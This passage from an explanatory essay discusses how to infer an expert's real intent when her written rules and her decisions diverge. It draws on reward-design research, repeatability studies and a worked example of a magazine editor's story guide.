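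If the editor had only confusing flashbacks in mind when she asked for chronological order, she would have picked the same stories from those she imagined under either "tell events in order" or "never leave the reader unsure when something happens." Her guide therefore gives the assistant no reason to prefer either reading when a story told backward in clear scenes arrives. Her word limit is different, because she must have had long stories in mind when she wrote it.

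Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe an approximation that treats a written objective as if the person had demonstrated the right behaviour β times in the cases she imagined. This puts rules and choices in the same terms, so the assistant can add the editor's imagined decisions to her real ones. He sets β higher the more he trusts her drafting.

A robot using this method avoids everything unfamiliar, so it will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The researchers suggest asking the designer further questions. They left systematic errors and tests with human designers to future work. Their model would infer the wrong intent from an editor who sets a low word limit because she expects writers to exceed it.

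Two later papers built on this idea. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the written objective works nearly as well as possible in the training cases. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) has designers write a separate objective for each environment, then combines the objectives by treating each as a separate observation. The editor could similarly write one guide for a beginners' issue and another for an advanced issue, and let the assistant work out a policy that explains both.

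### Speech and action as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this approach to many kinds of behaviour, including giving instructions, correcting a robot's arm and switching the robot off. They treat each behaviour as a choice from a set of options. To interpret that choice, an observer has to know what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to.

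If someone tells a robot not to go into the water, it could obey by standing still, but she probably doesn't want that, because she could have told it to stand still and didn't. If someone switches a robot off instead of letting it carry on, she presumably prefers a stationary robot to whatever it was about to do.

The editor could have printed any word limit, but she had to choose from the stories submitted. If she took a 4,500-word story because the only alternative was a dull short one, her choice is weak evidence that she likes long stories. An assistant who wrongly assumed that she had also turned down a dozen good short stories would conclude that she strongly prefers long ones. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk whenever the observer has to guess what the options were.

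They give the probability that a person chooses option c as

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × r) over all the options,

where r(c) is how much she wants what c leads to, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If one of two options is better by 1 and β is 2, she picks it 88 per cent of the time. Since β and r appear only as a product, reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. An editor who reliably picks what she wants and one who reliably picks what she doesn't want are again indistinguishable. The model excludes the second editor by assuming that β is positive.

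Statements and choices can each have their own β. The observer combines the two kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid if statements and choices are independent once the person's aim is known. If the editor wrote her guide to justify stories she had already accepted, multiplying would count some evidence twice.

### Combining a stated weight with a fitted weight

A simple calculation shows how much the result depends on the assumed errors. Suppose a programmer wants to know how much weight a doctor means to give family history. Her own account, converted to a standardised weight, gives 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, while a regression on her decisions gives 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05. The programmer starts with a flat prior (every weight is equally likely) and assumes that both errors follow a bell curve.

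He should then weight each figure by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which is 100 for her statement and 400 for her decisions:

(100 × 0.30 + 400 × 0.10) ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.14.

This is close to the regression's figure because the regression is more precise. But precision only measures random error. The doctor may also have a systematic tendency to neglect family history when she has 13 facts to combine. Suppose the programmer allows for a bias of unknown direction with a standard deviation of 0.15. The variance of the regression's figure rises from 0.05² to 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025, so its weight falls from 400 to 40:

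(100 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.10) ÷ (100 + 40) = 0.24.

He could equally suspect that her statement is biased, since she may have repeated a textbook. The table uses the same 0.15 for any source he suspects.

| Source that may be biased | Share of the weight given to her statement | Estimate | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Her decisions | 71% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
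| Her statement | 7% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Both | 43% | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Collecting more decisions would not settle the question. An unlimited number would remove all the random error from the regression, but the estimate that allows for bias in her decisions would move only from 0.243 to 0.238. The gap between her stated figure and the one estimated from her decisions doesn't show which is biased either. If neither were biased, a gap of 0.20 or more would arise by chance about one time in fourteen, and if there is a bias, it could be in her statement or her decisions. The programmer has to get the 0.15 from somewhere else, such as practical tests for bias.

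He also has to be sure that both figures measure the same thing. If her statement describes the policy she endorses and the regression describes what caused her past decisions, the two figures reflect different senses of intent, and their average may not describe either one.

### When no single objective works

Inverse reward design assumes that one true objective applies both to the cases the designer imagined and to the ones the robot meets. *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024) shows that sometimes there is no such objective. Its model starts with what a person expects to happen, such as which places a robot will visit or avoid. The person then writes an objective that would produce those outcomes if the world and the robot worked as she believes.

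For example, a woman wants a robot to visit her kitchen and her study. The robot earns points for every minute it spends in a room. It can stay in the first room it reaches or move on to the other, but it can't go back. She believes it will reach the kitchen first, so she makes minutes in the study worth more to get it to move on. In fact it reaches the study first and stays there. It would move on if minutes in the kitchen were worth more, but then it would stay in the kitchen in the house she imagines, so no set of points per minute works in both that house and the real one.

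A bonus for having visited both rooms would solve this particular problem, so the result depends on the kind of objective a person can write. Sreedharan and Mechergui propose that the robot instead infer the person's expectations, because those still apply when her beliefs about the house are wrong. The editor may have set her limit at 3,000 words because she wants stories that take twenty minutes to read and believes that learners read 150 words a minute. If they read only 100, an assistant who knew she expected twenty-minute stories would look for stories of 2,000 words.

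### What forced choices erase

Developers often learn what people want by making them choose between two options at a time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (July 2026), Flanigan and Si prove that such choices can reveal nothing about something a person cares about a great deal.

They consider someone who has to allocate two goods between two people. Suppose the goods are food parcels, and the people are her cousin and a stranger. She gives 90 per cent of the weight to treating them equally and 10 per cent to helping her family. A researcher asks who should get the first parcel, without saying who will get the second. Equality favours the stranger if the second parcel is going to the cousin, and favours the cousin if it is going to the stranger. If she gives both possibilities the same weight, these effects cancel, and she answers "my cousin" because of the family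 tie alone. She answers the same way about the second parcel. A model fitted to her answers would give both parcels to the cousin, which scores 0.10 by her own priorities, whereas giving them one each scores 0.95. Asking more questions of this kind can't correct the mistake, because equality never affects her answers.

An editor who wants variety in each issue has a similar priority. Whether she should take another sad story depends on the other seven stories in the issue, so asking her to compare two stories in isolation may not reveal this priority. She could state it directly, such as "no more than two sad stories an issue", and the assistant could also see it by looking at whole issues.

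Forcing people to pick can also hide indecision. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, such as hedging or correcting themselves, and eight did so in at least two choices.

To test how much this might matter, the researchers simulated people with five priorities who had to choose even when undecided. Some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and others favoured whoever was most like themselves. A standard learning program's estimates of the weights were off by between 14 and 24 per cent of the largest possible error. The decisions it recommended were nearly as good as possible on average, but in the worst cases they lost 21 per cent of the available value for the coin-flippers, 17 per cent for those who followed their top priority, and 39 per cent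 for those who favoured people like themselves.

The program estimated the simulated people's weights more accurately when they could report indecision. At a moderate level of indecision, its error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. With forced choices, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though those people followed exactly the response model the program assumed. Discarding the questions that people couldn't answer was worse still, with an error of 0.34. But the simulated people reported their indecision fairly accurately, and real people might say "I can't decide" to save effort.

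Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first and then using their choices to estimate the weights. This would suit people like the Plymouth doctors, who were better at naming what mattered than at saying how much each factor mattered. They have not fully worked out the proposal, and someone would still have to turn each stated priority into a formula. For instance, "Save as many people as possible" could mean saving the most people in as many cases as possible or in every case, and the person who said it may not know which she meant.

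## Deciding which record to trust by the kind of divergence

When a programmer combines a doctor's stated weight with the weight fitted to her choices, the result depends on which of the two he suspects of bias. He can't determine this from the calculation, so he has to find out why the weights differ. Under the hybrid position, neither an expert's rules nor her choices always take priority, and which to follow depends on the cause of each divergence. The programmer should follow the rule if the expert would disown the cause on learning of it. If she would stand by it, he should follow her choice and amend the rule.

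Economists sort consumers' choices in a similar way. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions under which people's choices are more likely to depart from their real interests: passive choice, complexity, little personal experience, marketing by third parties, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. The paper still treats choices as evidence of those interests, but not as identical to them.

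Under the hybrid position, an expert's intent is the policy she would endorse if she had the facts and time to think, not whatever motivated her in the past or the aim her job gives her.

| Kind of divergence | Usual signs | Test | What to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scattered cases with nothing in common, often borderline | Show her the same case again in disguise | The rule, unless her usual answer differs from it |
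| Bias | Cases share a feature that she would call irrelevant | Change that feature and nothing else | The rule |
| Tacit skill | Cases share nothing she can name, but her decisions turn out well | Check outcomes or colleagues' independent judgements | The choice |
| Unstated exception | Cases share a feature that she readily defends | Ask her for the feature and try it on new cases | The choice, with the rule amended |
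| Limited capacity | She neglects factors she calls important when there are many to consider | Show her fewer factors at once | Her list of factors, with weights from research |
| Outdated rule or choices | Divergences begin around a certain date | Compare earlier and later decisions | The newer policy, if she confirms it |
| Statement for an audience | Divergences occur mostly when nobody is checking | Compare what she does in public and in private | The choice |

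### Repeating a case to find noise

If an expert gives a different answer when she meets the same case again, her original decision is weak evidence of what she wants. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested how often 72 examiners repeated their decisions when comparing marks like those left at crime scenes with prints from known people. About seven months after an initial test, each examiner judged 25 of the same pairs again without being told they had seen them before. They repeated 89 per cent of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90 per cent of their decisions that the prints came from different fingers. When examiners changed their answer, they usually moved to "inconclusive" rather than the opposite conclusion.

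The test depends on the expert not recognising the case. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and faced the same choice on ten occasions over two weeks. The researchers changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them. A short story is much harder to disguise than a list of facts, and an editor who remembers one may repeat her old answer, which would make her decisions look steadier than they are.

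Experts can also repeat their mistakes. The fingerprint examiners wrongly ruled out about 9 per cent of the pairs that matched. They repeated 30 per cent of these errors, but would have repeated only about 9 per cent if the errors had been random. Something about certain pairs apparently misled them each time, so they wouldn't necessarily defend an answer they had repeated.

People can also answer a few repeated cases consistently when their overall policy is not steady. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 members of the public judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of three to five sessions, with six pairs repeated in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when some facts favoured one patient and some the other. The researchers also fitted a model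 to each person's decisions in each session and compared that person's models across sessions. Forty-nine people were in the steadier half of the group on the repeated pairs but in the less steady half on the model comparison.

### Changing a feature that should not matter

To test for bias, the assistant can show the editor a story again with a different address, much as a clerk could give a magistrate her old files without the photographs. He also has to show the editor some stories again unchanged, because she will reverse some decisions anyway. If she changes 10 per cent of her answers on unchanged stories and 12 per cent on those with a new address, he has learned very little, unless the changes mostly favour writers from one place.

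The swap can mislead if the feature carries information that the expert has good reason to use. Suppose a story is full of Glasgow dialect, and the editor trusts the dialogue more because the writer lives there. Removing the address removes a good reason for trusting the dialogue as well as a possible source of favouritism. The assistant should tell her what he found and ask whether the address ought to count before he calls it a bias. He can also miss a bias because he never thought of the feature or because the story reveals where the writer lives.

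### Checking skill against outcomes and colleagues

An expert who can't explain her departures may still be right to make them. If outcomes are available, the assistant can check whether the departures serve her aim. The residual correlation in the lens model equation does this for many cases at once. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition help him judge how likely she is to be skilled in the first place. But the stories the editor rejects have no outcomes to check.

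Colleagues can judge those stories if they don't know her decision. Ulery et al. point out that even when researchers know whether two fingerprints match, they cannot independently check whether a smudged mark contains enough detail to justify a conclusion. The best evidence available is the collective judgement of other examiners.

Colleagues can share a mistake, however. In the initial fingerprint test, no two examiners wrongly matched the same pair of prints, so a second examiner would probably have caught a false match. But 85 per cent of examiners wrongly ruled out at least one true match, often on the same pairs. Two editors who trained at the same magazine could also agree because they learned the same prejudice.

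### Asking for the missing exception

If a divergence comes from an unstated exception, the expert should be able to say what makes the case different. But she may make up her mind while answering. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers asked people to explain their choices between kidney patients. While explaining, two participants changed their opinion on whether it mattered that a patient had dependents. A third began to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of quality of life after the transplant.

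Besides testing the exception on new stories, the assistant can have her judge her own reason later, without her name on it. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* with four people, who labelled whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed. They upheld 89 per cent of their own explanations, while a majority of the other three upheld 83 per cent.

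In one pair of sentences, a newspaper's price for carrying a printed insert might be as low as 5 or 6 cents according to the first, and could be as much as $5 according to the second. One person labelled the pair a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation for the label, even though two of the other three accepted it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if the person who gave it rejects all of their own explanations for it. This standard is a sensible way to find out what someone intended, because other people's approval doesn't restore a reason that its author has withdrawn. But the rejections are less independent than they look, since people saw everyone's explanations together and may have changed their minds after reading a better one.

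### Overload, old policies and audiences

Showing the Plymouth doctors fewer facts at once would help show whether overload made them neglect family history. But a short list can also draw attention to a fact that a doctor would otherwise have thought unimportant, so a larger weight on family history might reflect how the researcher presented the case.

Overload can make people seem to have changed how they decide. Among the people Keswani and colleagues studied, those who answered repeated pairs most consistently tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have become tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most to them, in which case their earlier decisions better represent what they wanted. But the later decisions would be the better guide if practice had helped them work out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices aren't enough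 to tell which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

When a policy has changed, dates help show which record is current. If the editor's acceptances of long stories all come after a certain spring, her guide may be out of date, and the assistant can fit one model to her decisions before that spring and another to those after it. But if she rewrote the guide last month, her earlier choices are out of date, and a model fitted to two years of files would bring back a policy she has abandoned. Her acceptances can also shift because writers start submitting different stories, so he should compare similar stories from both periods and ask her whether she meant to change her policy.

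Experts also state rules to explain or justify their decisions to other people. *CritLens* (2026), which describes a program that helps people weigh product reviews, notes that explicit criteria help people communicate and persuade when they have to justify a decision, as in a company's report on what it bought. A purchasing manager might list price, quality and delivery in such a report because her directors expect it, when she actually chose the supplier because its engineers answer the telephone.

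Someone could test for this by comparing decisions the directors will review with decisions they won't. If she follows the list only when they are looking, her unobserved choices are better evidence of what she is trying to do. But people may take less care when nobody is checking, and a careless purchase tells us little about her aims.

### Two hundred submissions

In this invented example, the editor of the learners' magazine comes back from leave and screens 200 new submissions. A first reader has already removed the badly written ones. A story passes if it follows the guide's three rules on length, narrator and order of events.

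Call the way she would decide if she never slipped her settled policy. It includes any steady biases as well as her skill and her exceptions, and it differs from the guide on 20 stories. She also slips at random on 10 per cent of all the stories and does the opposite of what her settled policy requires. The expected numbers are

- 180 × 0.10 = 18 slips on stories where her settled policy matches the guide
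- 20 × 0.90 = 18 settled departures from the guide.

The assistant therefore finds 36 divergences. On the other two of the 20 stories, a slip happens to bring her decision back into line with the guide, so the assistant counts two settled departures among the 164 agreements.

Some months later, he shows her the 36 stories again, mixed in with others. She slips at the same rate as before.

| | Divergences | Same answer again | Changed answer |
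|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 18 | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| Settled departures | 18 | 16.2 | 1.8 |
| Total | 36 | 18 | 18 |

Half her answers change on the repetition. Before it, a divergence was as likely to be a slip as a settled departure, but about nine in ten of the 18 that persist are settled, and the other two or so are slips she made twice. If he showed her these 18 a third time and kept only the ones she decided the same way again, about 15 would remain with hardly any slips among them, but he would lose one or two settled departures.

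He can't estimate her slip rate from these 36 stories, because many are there only because she slipped on them. He needs a random sample of all 200. If s is her slip rate, she repeats a decision when she slips both times or neither time, so the share she repeats is

(1 − s)² + s².

With a slip rate of 10 per cent, this is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, or 82 per cent, assuming every story is equally easy to get wrong. If her slips recurred as often as the fingerprint examiners' wrong exclusions, about five of the 18 slips would persist instead of two.

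Next, he sorts the 18 divergences that persist:

- Six are stories by writers from her home town, which she accepted although they broke the guide. She says that a writer's address should make no difference, and when he removes the addresses, she turns down all six. Slips alone would have reversed fewer than one of them on average. He counts these as bias and follows the guide.
- Five she defends at once. Three are long stories in short sentences, and two run backwards in clear scenes. Both exceptions predict her decisions on new stories, so he follows her choices and amends the guide.
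- Four passed the guide, but she turned them down because they "go dead". She can't explain further. Two editors with similar aims read them among other stories, without knowing her decision, and turned down all four. He treats this as skill.
- Three remain unresolved. She accepted each of them twice without being able to say why, no suspect feature made a difference, and the other editors disagreed.

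The revised guide reads as follows:

1. A story may have up to 3,000 words, or up to 5,000 if its sentences average no more than ten words.
2. It should have one narrator.
3. It should tell events in chronological order, unless each scene makes clear when it happens.
4. An assistant removes writers' names and addresses before anyone else reads the stories.
5. An experienced editor reads every story that passes and may turn it down without giving a reason.

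The fifth rule allows for skill that nobody has managed to describe. The new guide can also reveal hidden departures. If the editor mistakenly rejected a long story written in short sentences, her decision agreed with the old guide but conflicts with the new one, so the assistant will now notice it. Showing her all 164 agreements again would be a poor way to find such stories, because she would change about 18 answers and only about two of those changes would reveal a settled departure.

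If the assistant had copied the editor's decisions on the 36 divergences, he would have reproduced all 18 slips and six biased choices. If he had always followed the old guide, he would have missed nine decisions that she had good reason to make. The guide does better largely because she slips so often. If her slip rate were about 2 per cent and the mixture of other causes were the same, copying her decisions and following the guide would do about equally well.

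### Who decides what counts as a bias?

The assistant classified the home-town stories as bias because the editor said addresses should not count. If she had said the magazine should support local writers, the same six acceptances would have been an unstated exception. The swap test shows that the address affected her decisions, but it can't show whether she was wrong to let it. Critics can therefore say the method is circular, because the assistant must know what she values before he can sort the evidence of what she values.

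The same problem arises with noise. *consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone who wants a certain amount of company in an average week. If this person seeks people out on Monday and avoids them on Thursday, an observer could call the desire an inconsistency to correct or a sensible preference about the whole week. An editor who takes a sad story in March and refuses a similar one in April may also be keeping a balance.

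A more radical criticism is that removing errors may not leave a definite preference. Infante et al., in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a cafeteria where people are more likely to take cream cake if it is prominently displayed. Some economists want to work out what customers would choose if they had full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. Infante et al. imagine a customer called SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. They see no obvious reason why the cake's position should stop affecting what SuperReasoner takes. By reasoning better, he could work out what the cake contains and what it will do to his health, but perhaps not how much he should care about its taste.

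*The econ within or the econ above* defends *preference purification*, the critics' name for removing supposed mistakes from choices. It argues that the idea can rest on standards of coherence between a person's attitudes, without supposing that a perfectly rational agent is hidden inside her. Experts also have more guidance than Joe does. The editor has an aim from her job, and she can consult her profession's standards, her readers and her own earlier reasons. She can judge whether addresses should count without first deciding about any of the six stories, so her general judgement gives some independent check on her particular choices.

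That answer makes the circle less worrying, but it also shows that the hybrid position isn't neutral. Her considered opinion of a cause always decides which record the assistant trusts, even when that record is a choice she can't explain. A defender of stated rules could fairly call this a victory for the reflective side. But she forms that opinion after seeing her choices and the test results, and it may be very different from the guide she started with.

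Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, report that economists do not agree on how to infer what is good for people from inconsistent choices, and ask theorists to state the values they rely on. Before he opens the files, the assistant can similarly ask the editor to list which influences she would disown. She should be able to add to the list later, because nobody can foresee every influence, but he should record when she does.

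### The assistant's power over the editor

The assistant decides which stories to retest, which features to swap and which colleagues to consult. If he dislikes long stories, he may look hard for biases behind the editor's decisions to accept them and never question her decisions to reject them. The guide published under her name could then reflect his taste instead of hers.

In an extreme case described by Infante et al., a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose past survey answers about risky treatments contradict one another. Under one proposal, analysts would estimate how the patient distorted probabilities and exaggerated losses in his answers, replace those distortions with the values that a standard theory of rational choice requires, and use the corrected model to choose the treatment. The patient can't tell them if he meant to give losses extra weight.

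In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira (2022) proposes letting people decide which of their own conflicting choices others should respect. In his example, Norah picks an apple when she orders a snack a week ahead, but takes a chocolate bar when the day comes. An observer who trusts only choices that stay the same in every situation can't say which snack is better for her, while one who trusts only calm deliberation will probably say the apple. Ferreira would ask Norah which choice she would now want herself to make. If she says the chocolate bar, the observer should respect that choice, even if it was the more impulsive one.

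By the same principle, the assistant should propose causes and the editor should accept or reject them. Ferreira admits that such answers can be dishonest, strategic or sensitive to the wording of the question, so the editor's approval doesn't replace the tests. The assistant can limit his influence by randomly choosing which stories to retest and by testing some decisions that agreed with the guide.

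Ferreira is concerned with what is good for people by their own standards, whereas an expert's decisions affect others. Suppose a doctor learns that she treats patients with a certain accent less readily and says she is happy to continue. The accent's influence is then part of her intent, not a bias in the sense used here. Her hospital still has good reason to refuse to carry out that intent.

### Decisions with more than one cause

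A divergence may have more than one cause, though sorting divergences into groups suggests that each has only one. For example, a long story in short sentences might also come from a writer in the editor's home town, and either could influence her choice. To separate the two influences, the assistant could prepare four versions of the story, with and without the writer's address and with short or long sentences, and show them to her over a long period or to similar editors at once. With one story and one editor, he will rarely be able to separate them cleanly.

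He often doesn't need to separate the influences fully. He needs to know what she decides when the one she disowns is absent. If she still accepts the story without the address, the exception is enough to support it. If she accepts it only with the address, he should turn it down, even though short sentences also counted in its favour.

Cases that combine skill and bias are harder. A nurse's sense that a baby looks ill may draw on both real signs of infection and an unfair impression of the parents, and she may be unable to say how much each contributes. Hiding the parents from her would remove that impression, but it might also hide useful information about how the baby responds to them. The hospital could check whether she is right less often about the babies of parents she distrusts, but it would need many cases.

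### Defaults for unresolved cases

The assistant still has three stories that fit no group, which may be slips. About two of the 18 persisting divergences were slips that the editor made twice. She had no reason for them, so they are more likely to be among the unresolved cases than among those she could explain. If both are unresolved, only about one of the three stories reflects her settled policy, even though about nine in ten of the 18 divergences do.

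Either answer may also have been acceptable. According to an LSE blog post, many of our basic desires are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to balance them. Unless we have specific reason to suspect a mistake, such as a false belief, inconsistent choices may contain no error. An editor who wants stories to be both clear and surprising could reasonably accept or reject a story that is slightly better in one way and slightly worse in the other.

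He needs a default in either case. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI system that learned from people's choices with one that followed their written instructions, and found that people conveyed their preferences better through choices. Many also misjudged which system served them better and let the less accurate one decide for them. These results give some support for following the editor's choices and a reason not to rely on her guess about which record represents her better. But the people in the study were expressing their own preferences, whereas an expert can choose badly by the standards of her job. The choices still unresolved after the tests also lack the most obvious support.

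The cost of each possible mistake matters too. Let p be the probability that the editor would stand by her choice, a the cost of following the choice if she wouldn't, and b the cost of following the rule if she would. The expected cost of following the choice is (1 − p) × a, and that of following the rule is p × b. Choices are therefore the better default when

p > a ÷ (a + b).

Asking the expert is better than relying on either the stated rationale or the revealed choices if the answer is reliable and the loss from asking is smaller than the expected loss from each record. The table uses invented losses, with p set to 0.4 and the loss from asking set to 1.

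| Decision | a | b | Expected cost of following the choice | Expected cost of following the rule | Best default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a story on a shortlist | 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 2 | Follow the choice |
| Printing a story when another good one is ready | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0.4 | Follow the rule |
| Giving a drug that the doctor's own rule forbids | 100 | 50 | 60 | 20 | Ask |

Shortlisting a story doesn't commit the magazine to printing it, so the assistant can follow the editor's choice even though she would probably not stand by it. Printing the story is harder to undo and gains little when a good substitute is available. Wrongly giving or wrongly withholding the drug could badly harm the patient, while calling the doctor takes little effort. If nobody can reach the doctor in time, following the rule is the safer default, unless leaving the patient untreated is far more dangerous than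 giving the drug.

Someone who knows what the decisions are for has to judge how bad each kind of mistake is. The publisher may care more about readers who give up, and the editor about losing good stories, so they should agree on the defaults before a particular story gives either of them a reason to prefer one answer.
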